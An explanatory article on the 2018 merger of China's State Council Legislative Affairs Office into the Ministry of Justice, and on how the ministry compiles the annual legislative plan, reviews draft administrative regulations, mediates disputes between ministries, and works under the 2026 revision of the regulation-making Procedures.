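# China's Ministry of Justice and the 2018 merger with the State Council Legislative Affairs Office

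## How the Legislative Affairs Office became part of the Ministry of Justice

China's Ministry of Justice runs the prisons and supervises lawyers and notaries. In March 2018, China abolished the Legislative Affairs Office (国务院法制办公室), a legal staff that worked directly for the cabinet, and the ministry took over its job of managing the preparation of government legislation. The ministry's officials now compile the cabinet's yearly list of planned legislation, examine and rewrite drafts from other ministries, and mediate when ministries disagree about them.

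The State Council is China's cabinet. Under the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (1982), which was in force at the time of the merger, the Premier heads the State Council, and its other members include the Vice-Premiers, the State Councillors, and the ministers in charge of the ministries and commissions. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature. It meets in full once a year, normally in March, and its Standing Committee (NPCSC) passes most of the country's laws between sessions.

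### Laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules

The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023), known in English as the Legislation Law, sets out the ranks of Chinese legislation. Laws rank below the constitution, and only the Congress or its Standing Committee can pass them.

Administrative regulations (行政法规) come next. A document belongs to this rank only if the State Council issues it by an order that the Premier signs, according to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), an issue of a newsletter about the Chinese legislature. For regulations on national defence, the chairman of the Central Military Commission also signs, according to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020). More than 600 are in force, by the count in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a news report on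 a 2026 government press conference.

Departmental rules (部门规章) rank lower still. The State Council's *法规规章备案审查条例* (2024), a regulation on the filing and review of lower-ranking legislation, defines them as rules that ministries, commissions, the central bank, the National Audit Office and certain other agencies make within their remits, based on laws and the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders.

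Titles only partly indicate rank. The State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), the Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Regulations (hereafter the Procedures), bars ministries from calling their own rules *tiaoli* (条例), the usual title of an administrative regulation. But the State Council can also title its regulations "provisions" (规定) or "measures" (办法), which ministries use too.

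A ministry can issue a departmental rule on its own authority. To override another ministry's rules, it needs an administrative regulation or a law, and the draft must go through the State Council. The Legislative Affairs Office reviewed these drafts until 2018, when the Ministry of Justice took over that role.

### The two bodies before 2018

The Legislative Affairs Office was an administrative office, not a ministry. In the Organic Law, the National People's Congress had allowed the State Council to set up such offices to help the Premier with particular kinds of business. The director held a minister's rank, but the office had no sector of its own to govern. Its departments followed the fields of the ministries: one for finance; one for industry, communications and commerce; one for agriculture, natural resources and the environment; and so on. The office also handled administrative reconsideration,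 the procedure by which someone asks a higher authority to overturn an agency's decision.

One of the office's last large jobs was revising the Procedures for formulating administrative regulations. The draft went out for public comment in July 2017. According to China Daily's *China solicits opinion on procedures to formulate administrative regulations* (2017), the office said the State Council's plan for that year listed the revision as an urgent reform project.

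Some accounts date the first Bureau of Legislative Affairs, the office's predecessor, to 1949 and others to 1954. For a bureau of the State Council, 1954 is the safer date because the cabinet had a different name until the constitution of September that year, though it had some legal staff earlier. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' careers, lists Ren Jianxin as a clerk in the State Council's bureau from 1949 to 1959, which seems to support the earlier date, but the entry probably combines two employers.

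The first bureau closed in 1959. In 1986 the State Council merged two smaller units into a new Bureau of Legislative Affairs, which the Legislative Affairs Office replaced in 1998. The careers of two officials are consistent with these later dates. Yang Jingyu directed the bureau from 1991 until 1998. According to China Vitae, Cao Kangtai became a deputy director of the new office in 1998 and its director in 2002.

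The government of the People's Republic founded the Ministry of Justice in 1949, abolished it in 1959 and restored it in 1979. Just before the merger, the ministry's responsibilities were those set out in provisions that the State Council's General Office had issued in 2008. China Services Info's *China's judicial administration* (2018) lists fourteen items, most of which concern institutions and professions: prisons, drug rehabilitation centres, lawyers, notaries, legal aid, forensic examiners, people's mediation, community correction and the national judicial examination. The ministry also taught the public the basics of the law, helped negotiate treaties on judicial assistance, and managed the guns, uniforms and police cars of its own system.

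Legislation appeared only in the first of the fourteen items, under which the ministry drafted laws and regulations in its own field and made its own departmental rules. None of the items gave it a say in other ministries' drafts. If the Ministry of Justice wanted a new administrative regulation on legal aid, for example, it had to send its text to the Legislative Affairs Office, as other ministries did.

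### The merger of March 2018

On 13 March 2018, State Councillor Wang Yong presented the first session of the 13th NPC with a plan to restructure the State Council. Xinhua's *State Council to abolish legislative affairs office* (2018) reported that the plan would abolish the Legislative Affairs Office and transfer its duties to a restructured Ministry of Justice. The delegates adopted the plan on 17 March. It left the State Council with 26 ministries and commissions besides its General Office, according to Xinhua's *List of ministries, commissions of China's cabinet after reform* (2018).

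China has carried out reorganisations on this scale every five or six years, and NPC Observer (2018) counted this one as the eighth since 1982. The Legislative Affairs Office dated from 1998, the year of an earlier reorganisation.

On 21 March, the Communist Party's Central Committee published a wider plan that covered the Party's own organs and the NPC's committees as well as the State Council. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2021). Item 32, on the Ministry of Justice, gives the official reasons for the merger. The Central Committee wanted to strengthen the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over the building of a law-based government, and to coordinate the work of making administrative legislation, enforcing it, managing legal affairs, and teaching the public about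 the law.

These reasons are very general. For some other mergers in the same plan, the Central Committee named the problems it meant to fix. It cited unclear duties, overlapping supervision and gaps in banking and insurance regulation, and repeated inspections and blind spots in auditing. Item 32 names no such problem with the Legislative Affairs Office, and the published plan offers no evidence that the old arrangement had worked badly. The stated case for the merger rests on Party leadership and the convenience of having related legal work in one ministry.

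The same item lists what the enlarged ministry was to do:

- draft relevant laws and administrative regulations;
- coordinate legislation, review legislation that other bodies file with the State Council, and interpret regulations;
- coordinate the enforcement of administrative law across agencies;
- guide administrative reconsideration and respond to litigation;
- spread knowledge of the law;
- manage prisons, drug rehabilitation and community correction;
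- manage lawyers, notaries, forensic appraisal and arbitration;
- handle the country's judicial assistance work.

The Central Committee put the new duties at the head of this list. Of the first four, only drafting in the ministry's own field appears among the fourteen items of 2008. The second half of the list is mostly the 2008 remit in shorter form.

### Leaders and bureaus of the new ministry

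Fu Zhenghua was minister from March 2018 to April 2020, according to the list of ministers in Wikipedia's *Ministry of Justice of the People's Republic of China*. Yuan Shuhong, rather than Fu, held the ministry's top Party post and was also a vice-minister. Yuan came from the Legislative Affairs Office, where he had been a deputy director since 2009 and Party secretary since February 2017.

A Chinese ministry's main decisions go through its Party group, the committee of senior officials led by the Party secretary. Although the ministry had formally absorbed the smaller office, that office's Party chief now led the ministry's Party group, which suggests that the legislative side was not subordinate in the merger. The posts of minister and Party secretary remained separate until August 2021, when Tang Yijun, minister since April 2020, also became Party secretary. The Ministry of Justice's *About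 Us* page lists He Rong, minister since February 2023, in both posts.

Four bureaus do the legislative work. In the Ministry of Justice's *Departments* (2019), a directory from June of that year, they divide it by subject:

| Bureau | Field |
|---|---|
| First Bureau of Legislation | Political and cultural affairs; also interprets administrative regulations and answers questions about applying them |
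| Second Bureau of Legislation | The economy |
| Third Bureau of Legislation | Social affairs |
| Fourth Bureau of Legislation | Ecology |

Each bureau both drafts and reviews the laws and administrative regulations in its field. The division follows the Party's "five in one" layout for national development, which covers economic, political, cultural, social and ecological work. The four bureaus divide these five areas among them. The Legislative Affairs Office had grouped its departments by the ministries they dealt with, so some drafting ministries presumably had a new counterpart after 2018.

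Separate bureaus of the Ministry of Justice do the office's other work. The Bureau of Administrative Reconsideration and Response handles cases in which the applicant asks the State Council itself to rule, and another bureau coordinates and supervises the enforcement of administrative law.

### The Party commission's office

The Party's plan of 21 March also set up the Central Commission for Comprehensively Ruling the Country According to Law (中央全面依法治国委员会). The commission makes decisions on legal policy for the Central Committee and coordinates legislation, law enforcement, the courts and public observance of the law. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs it, and his deputies include the Premier and the chairman of the NPCSC. Item 2 of the plan, in CSET's translation, puts the commission's office in the Ministry of Justice.

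Housing the commission's office partly compensates the Ministry of Justice for a loss of position. The Legislative Affairs Office owed much of its influence to its place beside the Premier, whereas the ministry is formally equal to the ministries whose drafts it examines, and it is not clear that it can arbitrate among them. The commission's office gives it a working connection to a Party body that stands above the whole State Council, which other ministries have to take into account if they resist its legal advice.

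The ministry's connection to the commission is easy to overrate, though, because the minister does not head the commission's office and other government bodies have similar arrangements. Guo Shengkun headed the office from 2018, and Chen Wenqing has headed it since 2023. Both already headed the Party commission that oversees the police and the courts when they took the post. In the same plan, the Central Committee placed the office of its auditing commission in the National Audit Office, the secretariat of its education group in the Ministry of Education, and the office of its rural work group in the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs. Each of those three therefore has a Party office of its own when it disagrees with the Ministry of Justice.

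### The change of name in the Procedures

The merger required no change to the rules for making administrative regulations. The State Council had issued the Procedures in November 2001, and Premier Li Keqiang signed the order revising them on 22 December 2017, less than three months before Wang Yong presented the restructuring plan. The State Council (2017) set 1 May 2018 as the revision's effective date, by which time the Legislative Affairs Office had been gone for about six weeks.

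The Procedures assign the work to "the State Council's legislative affairs body" (国务院法制机构) rather than to the Legislative Affairs Office by name, so the office's disappearance left no gap in the text. That body invites suggestions from the public (Article 8), draws up the annual legislative plan (Article 9), reviews the drafts that ministries submit (Article 18), tries to reconcile ministries that disagree (Article 23), and proposes that the State Council's executive meeting take up a finished draft (Article 25). The phrase describes a fairly common function, and Article 33 uses the same noun, 法制机构, for the legal staffs of provincial governments and individual ministries. Once the NPC had approved the transfer of duties, the Ministry of Justice fitted the description. NPC Observer reads the phrase this way, and the Library of Congress likewise treats the ministry as the office's successor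 under the Procedures.

The wording changed eight years later, when Premier Li Qiang signed an order on 15 May 2026 with a new revision of the Procedures, in force since 1 July. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that the State Council now asks for faster work on regulations that are urgently needed, narrow in scope and largely undisputed. An official of the Ministry of Justice explained the changes to Zhang (2026), a reporter for the *People's Daily*, and called the body in charge the 国务院法治部门, "the State Council's rule-of-law department", instead of the 国务院法制机构.

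The change from "legal system" (法制) to "rule of law" (法治), the term in the name of the Party's commission, can't be heard in speech because both are pronounced *fǎzhì*. The change from *jigou* (机构) to *bumen* (部门) is more relevant to the merger. *Jigou* can mean almost any organ or body, while the State Council used *bumen* in 2024 as its collective term for ministries and agencies of similar standing. The old phrase suited a staff office and a ministry equally well, while the new one suits a ministry better, although it doesn't name one. Officials have made clear that the Ministry of Justice fills the role. At the 2026 press conference, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, described the ministry's work as performing the functions of the "rule-of-law department", Huanqiu reported. He gave as examples its lead in drafting the Arbitration Law and the regulation on commercial mediation.

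## How the ministry compiles the State Council's annual legislative plan

The Ministry of Justice draws up the annual legislative plan, which lists draft laws the State Council intends to send to the NPCSC, administrative regulations it intends to issue itself, and the body drafting each main project. The 2026 plan came out on 11 May. The ministry compiled it under the 2017 version of the Procedures, which was still in force.

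### From application to publication

A ministry that wants a new administrative regulation must apply before the year's plan is drawn up. Under the State Council's 2017 revision of the Procedures, the application must explain the main problems the regulation would solve, the Party policies behind it and the main mechanisms it would create.

The Ministry of Justice must also invite proposals from the public. It did so in October 2024, according to NPC Observer, about seven months before the plan for 2025 appeared. The ministry has to assess these proposals along with the applications, but the Procedures do not require it to answer them.

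It then chooses among the projects. An administrative regulation can enter the plan if it meets these criteria:

- it carries out the Party's policies and decisions and suits the needs of reform, development and stability;
- practical experience with the reform in question is "basically mature";
- the problem lies within the State Council's powers and needs an administrative regulation from the State Council.

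Only the last criterion is a legal test. It excludes matters that require a law and those that a ministry could settle with a departmental rule. The other two criteria leave the Ministry of Justice a good deal of discretion.

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council must both approve the finished plan before the State Council's General Office issues it as a circular. The State Council's circular for 2025, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), records both approvals and is dated 4 May. Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) announced its public release ten days later. A note above the published text marks it as abridged, so the full plan may include other projects.

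The Procedures call for a plan at the start of each year, but recent plans have come out in May. The 2020 plan, drawn up during the pandemic, came out later, and China Daily's *State Council releases legislative work plan for 2020* (2020) reported it in July.

Once a project is on the list, the drafting ministry has to move it forward, and the Ministry of Justice monitors progress and follows up on delays. But the plan isn't binding, as NPC Observer points out. The Procedures contain no penalty for failing to finish a project within the year, and they allow the State Council to adjust the plan as circumstances change. Ministries can also keep working on projects that did not make the list, and in the 2025 plan the State Council told them to continue studying them. For companies preparing for new rules, the plan is therefore a forecast, and a regulation that isn't on the list can still appear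 within the year.

### Planning under the 2026 revision

In June 2025 the ministry published a draft revision of the Procedures that would have tightened the criteria for entering the plan. A regulation could have entered only if the drafting ministry had already submitted a draft for review and there was no major disagreement about it. NPC Observer read this as limiting the plan to projects at an advanced stage.

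The draft revision would also have required a ministry to get the Ministry of Justice's approval before submitting a draft that was not in the plan. This would have given the Ministry of Justice considerable power over bodies of equal rank, since it could have kept their unlisted drafts from reaching the State Council.

A ministry official described the final text, State Council Order No. 838, to Zhang of the *People's Daily* and mentioned neither proposal. The official went through the planning changes one by one, and either proposal would have been among the largest, so the State Council probably dropped or softened both. The official was only summarising, however, so the wording of the order would be stronger evidence.

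The changes the official did describe are milder. Ministries should apply for projects that are needed in practice and ready for legislation. When choosing among them, the Ministry of Justice considers how mature and urgent each one is, and emphasizes key areas, emerging areas and foreign-related matters. The ministry therefore weighs maturity, whereas the June draft required a project's text to have been submitted already before the project could enter the plan. Drafting ministries must also follow the plan strictly and apply "front-end assessment" (前置评估), a term the official did not explain.

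The final text includes a test for major disagreement, but only as a condition of the fast track for urgent regulations. The June draft had opened the fast track to any "important" regulation that the state urgently needed or the public eagerly awaited, even if it was broad or disputed.

The plan for 2027 will be the first that the ministry compiles under the new rules.

### The plan of 11 May 2026

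The State Council released its 2026 plan on the same day as the NPCSC released its own, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). An American legal news site carries a full translation of the State Council's plan in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). An introduction sets out policy themes, among them a promise of legislation on artificial intelligence that matches no numbered project. The projects themselves are in an annex:

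| | 2025 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Draft laws to send to the NPCSC | 16 | 14 |
| Draft laws in preparation | 25 | 28 |
| Administrative regulations to make or revise | 30 | 24 |
| Administrative regulations in preparation | 47 | 49 |
| Numbered projects that the Ministry of Justice drafts, alone or jointly | 1 law, 7 regulations | 1 law, 6 regulations |

The numbered lists have stayed about the same size for some years. China Daily reported that the 2020 lists contained 16 draft laws and 26 regulations.

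Projects "in preparation" have no number and no named drafting body. Each year, some of them become numbered projects. Seven of the draft laws in preparation in 2025 did so in 2026, including the revisions of the Teachers Law and the Customs Law, as did nine of the regulations. Most of the rest either stayed in preparation or disappeared from the plan.

The annex ends with an open category for urgent projects on reform, national security and foreign-related matters, projects for national defence, and anything else that the Party's Central Committee or the State Council assigns. Almost any new project could fit this category, so the leadership can add work during the year without amending the plan.

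The Ministry of Justice alone is drafting the revision of the Lawyers Law and three regulations. These regulations cover administrative reconsideration, local judicial offices, and foreign states' "undue extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning attempts to apply their laws to conduct outside their borders. The ministry is drafting three more regulations with other bodies, on outbound investment, supply chain security, and the unified national market (a policy of removing local barriers to trade within China).

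Lawyers, reconsideration and judicial offices fall within the ministry's own field. The other four projects would be hard to give to a single economic ministry, because each involves the responsibilities of several ministries. The Procedures allow the plan to assign drafting to the Ministry of Justice. The State Council's 2025 plan told the ministry to organise the drafting of urgent projects that the Party's Central Committee considers important. The ministry's seven regulations that year included one on express delivery and one on firms that help companies sell shares to the public. All these plans date from after the merger, so they can't show whether the ministry drafts more than the Legislative Affairs Office did.

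### Regulations signed before the plan came out

Premier Li Qiang had signed the first eight of the 2026 plan's 24 regulations by the time the plan appeared. The revised regulations implementing the Drug Administration Law came out on 27 January, according to NetEase, a Chinese news portal. The State Council (2026) printed the nature reserve regulations in its gazette of 20 February. Li had signed the agricultural census regulations by 26 March, the date of a Xinhua report reprinted in China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper. He signed the regulations on extraterritorial jurisdiction on 13 April, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The supply chain provisions appeared in the State Council (2026) gazette a week later, and the State Council issued the provisions on outbound investment on 5 May.

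The dates of the other two regulations have to be partly inferred. *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026), a law firm's review of the plans, gives the water supply regulations an approval date of 31 December 2025 and an effective date of 1 June 2026. Regulations normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so these were almost certainly published by early May. The reconsideration regulations became Order No. 836, which falls between No. 835 of 13 April and No. 837 of 5 May. The State Council (2026) printed them in the same issue of its gazette as the plan, which lists them as a task for the year.

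Some of these regulations did not appear in any published plan until after Li had signed them. The supply chain, extraterritorial jurisdiction and agricultural census regulations are missing from the public version of the 2025 plan, even from its lists of projects in preparation.

The 2025 plan listed the revision of the Procedures as a numbered project, but the 2026 plan listed it only as in preparation. The State Council had already approved the new text on 24 April, according to ADVANT Nctm, and Li signed it four days after the 2026 plan came out.

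The numbering of the regulations seems to reflect how close each one is to completion. After the first eight, the regulations implementing the Mineral Resources Law, number 10, appeared in the State Council (2026) gazette of 30 May, and Li signed number 15, on the protection of circuit layouts, on 23 July, according to the State Council's order. The 2025 list followed a similar pattern. The State Council issued number 6, on countering foreign sanctions, in March, before that year's plan was public, and number 14, on rural roads, in July. All seven regulations that missed the year were between numbers 18 and 29.

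Four of the Ministry of Justice's six regulations were among those already signed, compared with four of the other bodies' 18. But the 2025 plan does not show the ministry getting its own drafts through faster. Two of the ministry's seven regulations were delayed until 2026, a slightly higher share than the other bodies' five out of 23.

### Completion of the 2025 plan

ADVANT Nctm counted four of the 16 draft laws in the 2025 plan as still pending: those on road traffic safety, water, the People's Bank of China and finance. The firm calls it the NPCSC's plan, but the projects it counts are the State Council's. Five drafts are in both plans, including the revision of the Bidding and Tendering Law, which the firm did not count as pending.

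The firm describes the other eleven as "enacted or otherwise completed", which doesn't separate bills that have become law from those only sent to the legislature. The State Council's task is to send them, and it appears to have done so for all eleven, but at least five had yet to become law. At a State Council press conference on 27 May 2026, an NPCSC official presented the bills on farmland protection, social assistance, healthcare security and banking supervision as work for 2026. National Law Review noted that the NPCSC's plan for the year also included the revision of the Trademark Law.

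The firm counted seven administrative regulations carried over from a list of 30, which matches the plans if the revision of the Procedures is included. The State Council apparently finished the other 23, about three-quarters of the list, without listing them for a second year. By 11 June 2026 it had also approved five of the seven, leaving only the regulations on securities companies and on foundations outstanding.

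ADVANT Nctm attributes the delays to the difficulty of the subjects. This is plausible for some of the laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, which was written for human drivers and whose drafters now have to decide how to treat self-driving vehicles. It is less convincing for the regulations. The State Council approved the regulations on water supply and on drugs on 31 December 2025, and they missed the year only because the Premier signed them later.

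*State Council’s 2025 legislative agenda focuses on taxes and economic security* (2025), an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, called the plan a "laundry list" and warned that many items were at an early stage and might not be finished that year. The warning applies much more to the projects in preparation than to the numbered regulations. But the State Council finished a few projects in preparation early, including regulations implementing the Value-Added Tax Law, which it approved in December 2025.

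The State Council also passed regulations that were not in the plan. ADVANT Nctm found four in 2025, one of which created the K visa for young foreign specialists in science and technology. Other unplanned changes come in batches. In November 2026 the State Council amended 14 regulations and repealed four in a single decision, partly to reduce the number of plans that local governments have to write. The three regulations it named in the announcement, on archives, river channels and liability to sea passengers, are not in the 2026 plan.

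The State Council sent 60 bills to the NPCSC and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times from 2021 to 2025, vice-minister Wu Zeng said at the State Council press conference in May. That is an average of 12 bills and 33 regulations a year. The plans for 2025 and 2026 listed slightly more bills than that average and fewer regulations.

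## How the ministry drafts and reviews administrative regulations

After a ministry is assigned a regulation in the annual legislative plan, it writes a draft, consults on it and sends it to the State Council. The Ministry of Justice then examines the draft, consults again and rewrites it before the State Council's leaders see it.

The Procedures govern both rounds. The 2026 revision has 48 articles, according to Xinhua, and the State Council's 2017 version has 40, so most article numbers have probably changed. The Ministry of Justice official who explained the revision to Zhang of the *People's Daily* described additions to the existing steps but no change in their order, so the 2017 version is still a good guide to the sequence.

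### Drafting

In the 2017 numbering, Articles 11 to 17 cover drafting. A ministry can draft alone or with others. Article 12 sets standards for the content. Drafters should, for example, assign similar functions to a single agency and simplify formalities. When they impose obligations on people, they must also provide corresponding rights and a way to exercise them. When they give an agency a power, they must specify the conditions and procedure for using it.

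The drafting ministry must publish the draft with an explanation and normally allow at least 30 days for comment (Article 13), unless the State Council decides against publication. The original version of the State Council's *Regulation Regarding Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Ordinances* (2001) required drafters to seek citizens' opinions but did not require them to publish the draft.

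Drafters must also consult any ministry whose duties the regulation would affect (Article 14). If the draft deals with administrative licences, government funding, tax breaks or the division of duties between agencies, they need the consent of the relevant authorities, such as those in charge of staffing, finance or tax. Under the 2001 version, drafters had to seek agreement with every affected ministry, but they could submit the text without it if they explained why.

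Before sending the State Council a draft for review, the drafting ministry must talk to the Ministry of Justice (Article 10). The head of the drafting ministry signs the draft. Ministries that draft jointly must agree on the text before submitting it, and all their heads sign. An accompanying explanation covers the need for the regulation, its main mechanisms, the comments received, and any disagreements and how the drafters handled them. The ministry also attaches data, research reports and relevant Chinese and foreign legislation.

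### Examination by the Ministry of Justice

The Ministry of Justice examines the draft for review on behalf of the State Council. Under Article 18 it checks whether the draft:

- strictly implements the Party's policies and decisions, and complies with the constitution, the laws and the principles of the Legislation Law;
- meets the standards for content in Article 12;
- fits with existing administrative regulations;
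- deals correctly with the opinions of agencies, organisations and citizens on the main issues;
- raises any other matter that needs review.

The first criterion is both political and legal. In 2001 the State Council listed the constitution and the laws first, followed by "the guidelines and policies of the State". The 2017 revision put the Party's policies first.

The ministry may shelve a draft or return it to the drafters on any of four grounds (Article 19):

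- the basic conditions for the regulation are not yet mature, or have changed greatly;
- ministries disagree seriously about the main mechanisms, and the drafters lack the consent they need from the staffing, finance, tax or other authorities;
- the drafters did not carry out the required public consultation;
- the submission breaks the rules on signatures, supporting documents, or policy questions that the State Council has to decide.

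Three of these are fairly easy to verify, but "not yet mature" is much more open to interpretation. The 2017 version gives drafters no specific way to appeal a decision to shelve their text and sets no deadline for the examination.

If the draft goes forward, the ministry sends it, or a list of its main issues, to other ministries, local governments, organisations and experts (Article 20). Government bodies must reply in writing by a deadline, under an official seal that commits the institution rather than the official who wrote the reply. The ministry must also do local field research. It may publish the text for a second round of comment and hold hearings on drafts that greatly affect people's rights or have caused major disagreement.

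The ministry then revises the text "after consulting" the drafters (Article 24), but the article doesn't require their agreement. NPC Observer says the whole review amounts to another round of revisions, so a regulation can differ a good deal from the text its drafters signed.

### Disputes between ministries

One ministry's draft regulation often conflicts with another's interests. Two ministries may claim the same licensing power, for instance, or one may object to a duty that another wants to give it. Article 23 sets out what happens when ministries disagree about a draft's main mechanisms, its policy or the division of powers.

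When ministries disagree over a draft regulation, the Ministry of Justice first tries to mediate an agreement. On important and seriously disputed points, it may commission an assessment from experts, universities, research institutes or social organisations. If the ministries still disagree, the Ministry of Justice and the drafters report the dispute to the State Council's leaders, who try to mediate, or to the State Council for a decision. The report must include the main points in dispute, the ministries' opinions and the opinion of the Ministry of Justice.

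The Ministry of Justice can recommend a settlement but cannot impose one. The leaders will read its opinion alongside that of any ministry that still disagrees, which gives that ministry some reason to compromise earlier.

### From the executive meeting to filing

When the text is ready, the Minister of Justice proposes that the State Council's executive meeting consider it (Article 25). A 2023 draft revision of the State Council Organic Law lists the meeting's members as the Premier, the Vice-Premiers, the State Councillors and the secretary-general. Either the Ministry of Justice or the drafting ministry explains the text to them. The State Council can approve a regulation by circulating the papers without a meeting if the regulation is narrow in scope and everyone agrees, or if it fills in the details of a law.

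The Ministry of Justice then makes the changes the leaders asked for and submits the final text to the Premier, who signs the order issuing it. According to NPC Observer, the Premier typically signs a few weeks after the meeting.

The version in the State Council's gazette is the standard text. The State Council can waive the usual 30 days between publication and entry into force for national security, exchange rates or monetary policy, or when waiting would hinder the regulation's implementation. The State Council decision of November 2026 that amended 14 regulations took effect on the day of publication.

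The last step is filing the regulation with the NPCSC within 30 days of publication. Under the NPCSC's 2019 working rules, the State Council's General Office sends the paper copy. The NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission and the legislature's special committees share the review of filed documents. The commission is separate from the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office, which was abolished in 2018. The review often takes place after the regulation has taken effect.

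### Changes to drafting and review in 2026

Under the 2026 revision, part of the NPCSC's scrutiny happens earlier. If the Ministry of Justice thinks a draft for review raises a constitutional question, it must now ask the NPCSC's working bodies for their opinion, the official told Zhang. The ministry decides whether a draft raises such a question, so a problem it overlooks or prefers to ignore would still reach the NPCSC only when the regulation is filed. The official did not say whether the opinion is binding.

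The fast track is for urgent, eagerly awaited and narrow regulations without major disputes. Officials should respond quickly, improve their working methods and speed up the legislative work, but the official named no step they may skip and no deadline they must meet. The fast track requires only that there be no major dispute, while approval by circulation requires agreement on all sides, so a regulation could qualify for the fast track and still need an executive meeting.

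Before the revision, the ministry was already using what vice-minister Wu Zeng called "small, fast and flexible" legislation. At the State Council press conference in May 2026, Wu cited examples including rules on supplying international cruise ships in port and on intellectual property disputes with a foreign element.

Drafting ministries must now also seek the views of businesses, industry associations and chambers of commerce, and assess the timing and likely effects of a regulation. When they submit a draft for review, they must explain the risks they have assessed and how they would prevent or respond to them. According to NPC Observer, the June 2025 draft of the revision would have let the Ministry of Justice shelve or return a text with inadequate supporting information. The official's summary of the final version does not mention this power.

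### The revision of the Procedures, June 2025 to July 2026

The 2026 revision itself went through this process, with the Ministry of Justice preparing rules that would govern its own work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | The ministry publishes a draft for comment |
| 5 July 2025 | The comment period ends |
| 24 April 2026 | The State Council approves the text |
| 11 May 2026 | The State Council publishes its plan for 2026, with the revision only "in preparation" |
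| 15 May 2026 | Premier Li Qiang signs Order No. 838 |
| 30 May 2026 | The State Council's gazette carries the text |
| 1 July 2026 | The revision takes effect |

The public had 30 days to comment, the usual minimum. The State Council approved the text more than nine months after the comment period ended, and Li signed it three weeks later. The 11 May listing was out of date when it appeared. The ministry may have settled the plan's lists earlier in the year, when it did not expect approval so soon.

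After the comment period, the text grew from 46 articles in the June draft (Lexis China, *MOJ Invites Input on Regulations on Procedures*, 2025) to 48 in the version that the State Council (2026) printed in its gazette. The conditions for the fast track also became stricter.

The 2017 revision was faster, with about five months between the call for comments and the Premier's signature. The Legislative Affairs Office was in charge of it, so the body that reviews regulations also helped shape its own rules before the merger.

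### Output and the clean-up of existing regulations

Wu's total of 165 regulations made or revised from 2021 to 2025 counts a regulation again each time it changes (the unit is *jianci*, 件次), so the number of different regulations may be lower. In September 2025, the minister, He Rong, gave a total of 150, according to Xinhua's *China formulates, revises 150 sets of administrative regulations* (2025).

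The pace seems to have risen in 2025. The State Council filed 50 administrative regulations with the NPCSC that year, according to a December report by Shen Chunyao, the head of the Legislative Affairs Commission. The average for the previous four years was about 29, if the two counts are comparable. In 2026 the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects, including draft laws, by 16 September, according to the Xinhua news report *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (齐, 2026).

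After a regulation takes effect, the ministry drafts official interpretations of it, which have the same force as the regulation once the State Council approves them. It also answers questions from other agencies' legal staff about how to apply the regulation. Agencies can evaluate a regulation after it has been in use and consider the results when deciding whether to amend or repeal it.

Wu described a review of all the administrative regulations in force, more than 600, as the largest clean-up of its kind. Officials look for provisions that conflict with higher-ranking laws or no longer suit current policy. Wu also said the authorities had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven packages, on matters such as government reorganisation and the business environment. Many of these changes were probably small. For example, in its decision of November 2026, the State Council updated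 agency names and brought older regulations into line with newer legislation, including the revised Procedures.

Under the 2017 version, either the Ministry of Justice or another ministry could organise a clean-up. The 2026 revision gives that job to the Ministry of Justice, with the State Council's approval, and lets other ministries make suggestions.

### Authority over other ministries

The Ministry of Justice mediates between ministries of equal rank, but it is not as close to the Premier as the Legislative Affairs Office was. In *Chinese Government Reorganization*, a client alert published at the time of the merger, the American law firm WilmerHale predicted that moving the office would reduce the State Council's oversight and review of its ministries. The firm thought the change probably reflected the Premier's reduced standing.

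The rules give this prediction little support. The Legislative Affairs Office could not impose a settlement either. Under the 2001 version, it had to mediate and, if that failed, send the dispute to the State Council with the ministries' opinions and its own proposals. It could already shelve drafts, rewrite them after consulting the drafters, and propose them for the executive meeting. In the 2017 revision, before the merger, the State Council added outside assessments and mediation by its leaders. The Ministry of Justice inherited all these powers. The official who explained the 2026 revision mentioned no change to how disputes are settled.

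The merger may have raised the formal rank of the official who oversees the review of draft regulations, because the minister of justice is a member of the State Council and the director of the Legislative Affairs Office was not. The minister has no seat at the State Council's executive meeting, and neither did the director.

The ministry can also draw on its connection to the Party, since it houses the office of the Party's commission on law-based governance. An article the State Council added in 2017 requires officials to report certain regulations to the Party's Central Committee. These are regulations that supplement laws on political matters and important regulations that make major changes to economic, cultural, social or ecological policy. For these regulations, a drafting ministry that persuades the Premier may still have to satisfy the Party leadership.

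None of this shows how readily ministries give way. The Legislative Affairs Office may have had easier access to the Premier, and officials may have treated its objections as a sign of what the Premier would accept. The best evidence would be the number of disputes that reached the State Council's leaders before and after 2018, and how often the leaders sided with the mediator. The output figures are a poor substitute, because a weak mediator could get just as many regulations through by deferring to the stronger ministries.

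In June 2025, the ministry proposed to control which unlisted drafts reach the State Council. The proposal is weak evidence of how much authority the ministry has. If the State Council's leaders rejected it, the ministry's authority has limits, but that would not show that the Legislative Affairs Office had more authority before the merger.

The Premier's influence, which WilmerHale discusses, may matter more than the merger. Unresolved disputes went to the State Council's leaders before the merger and still do, and any body that relies on the Premier's backing has less influence if the Premier has less.

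### Review of the ministry's own drafts

The Ministry of Justice also reviews regulations it has written itself, such as its own projects in the annual plan. Wu listed regulations on registering social organisations and on supervising administrative law enforcement among the drafts the ministry had led.

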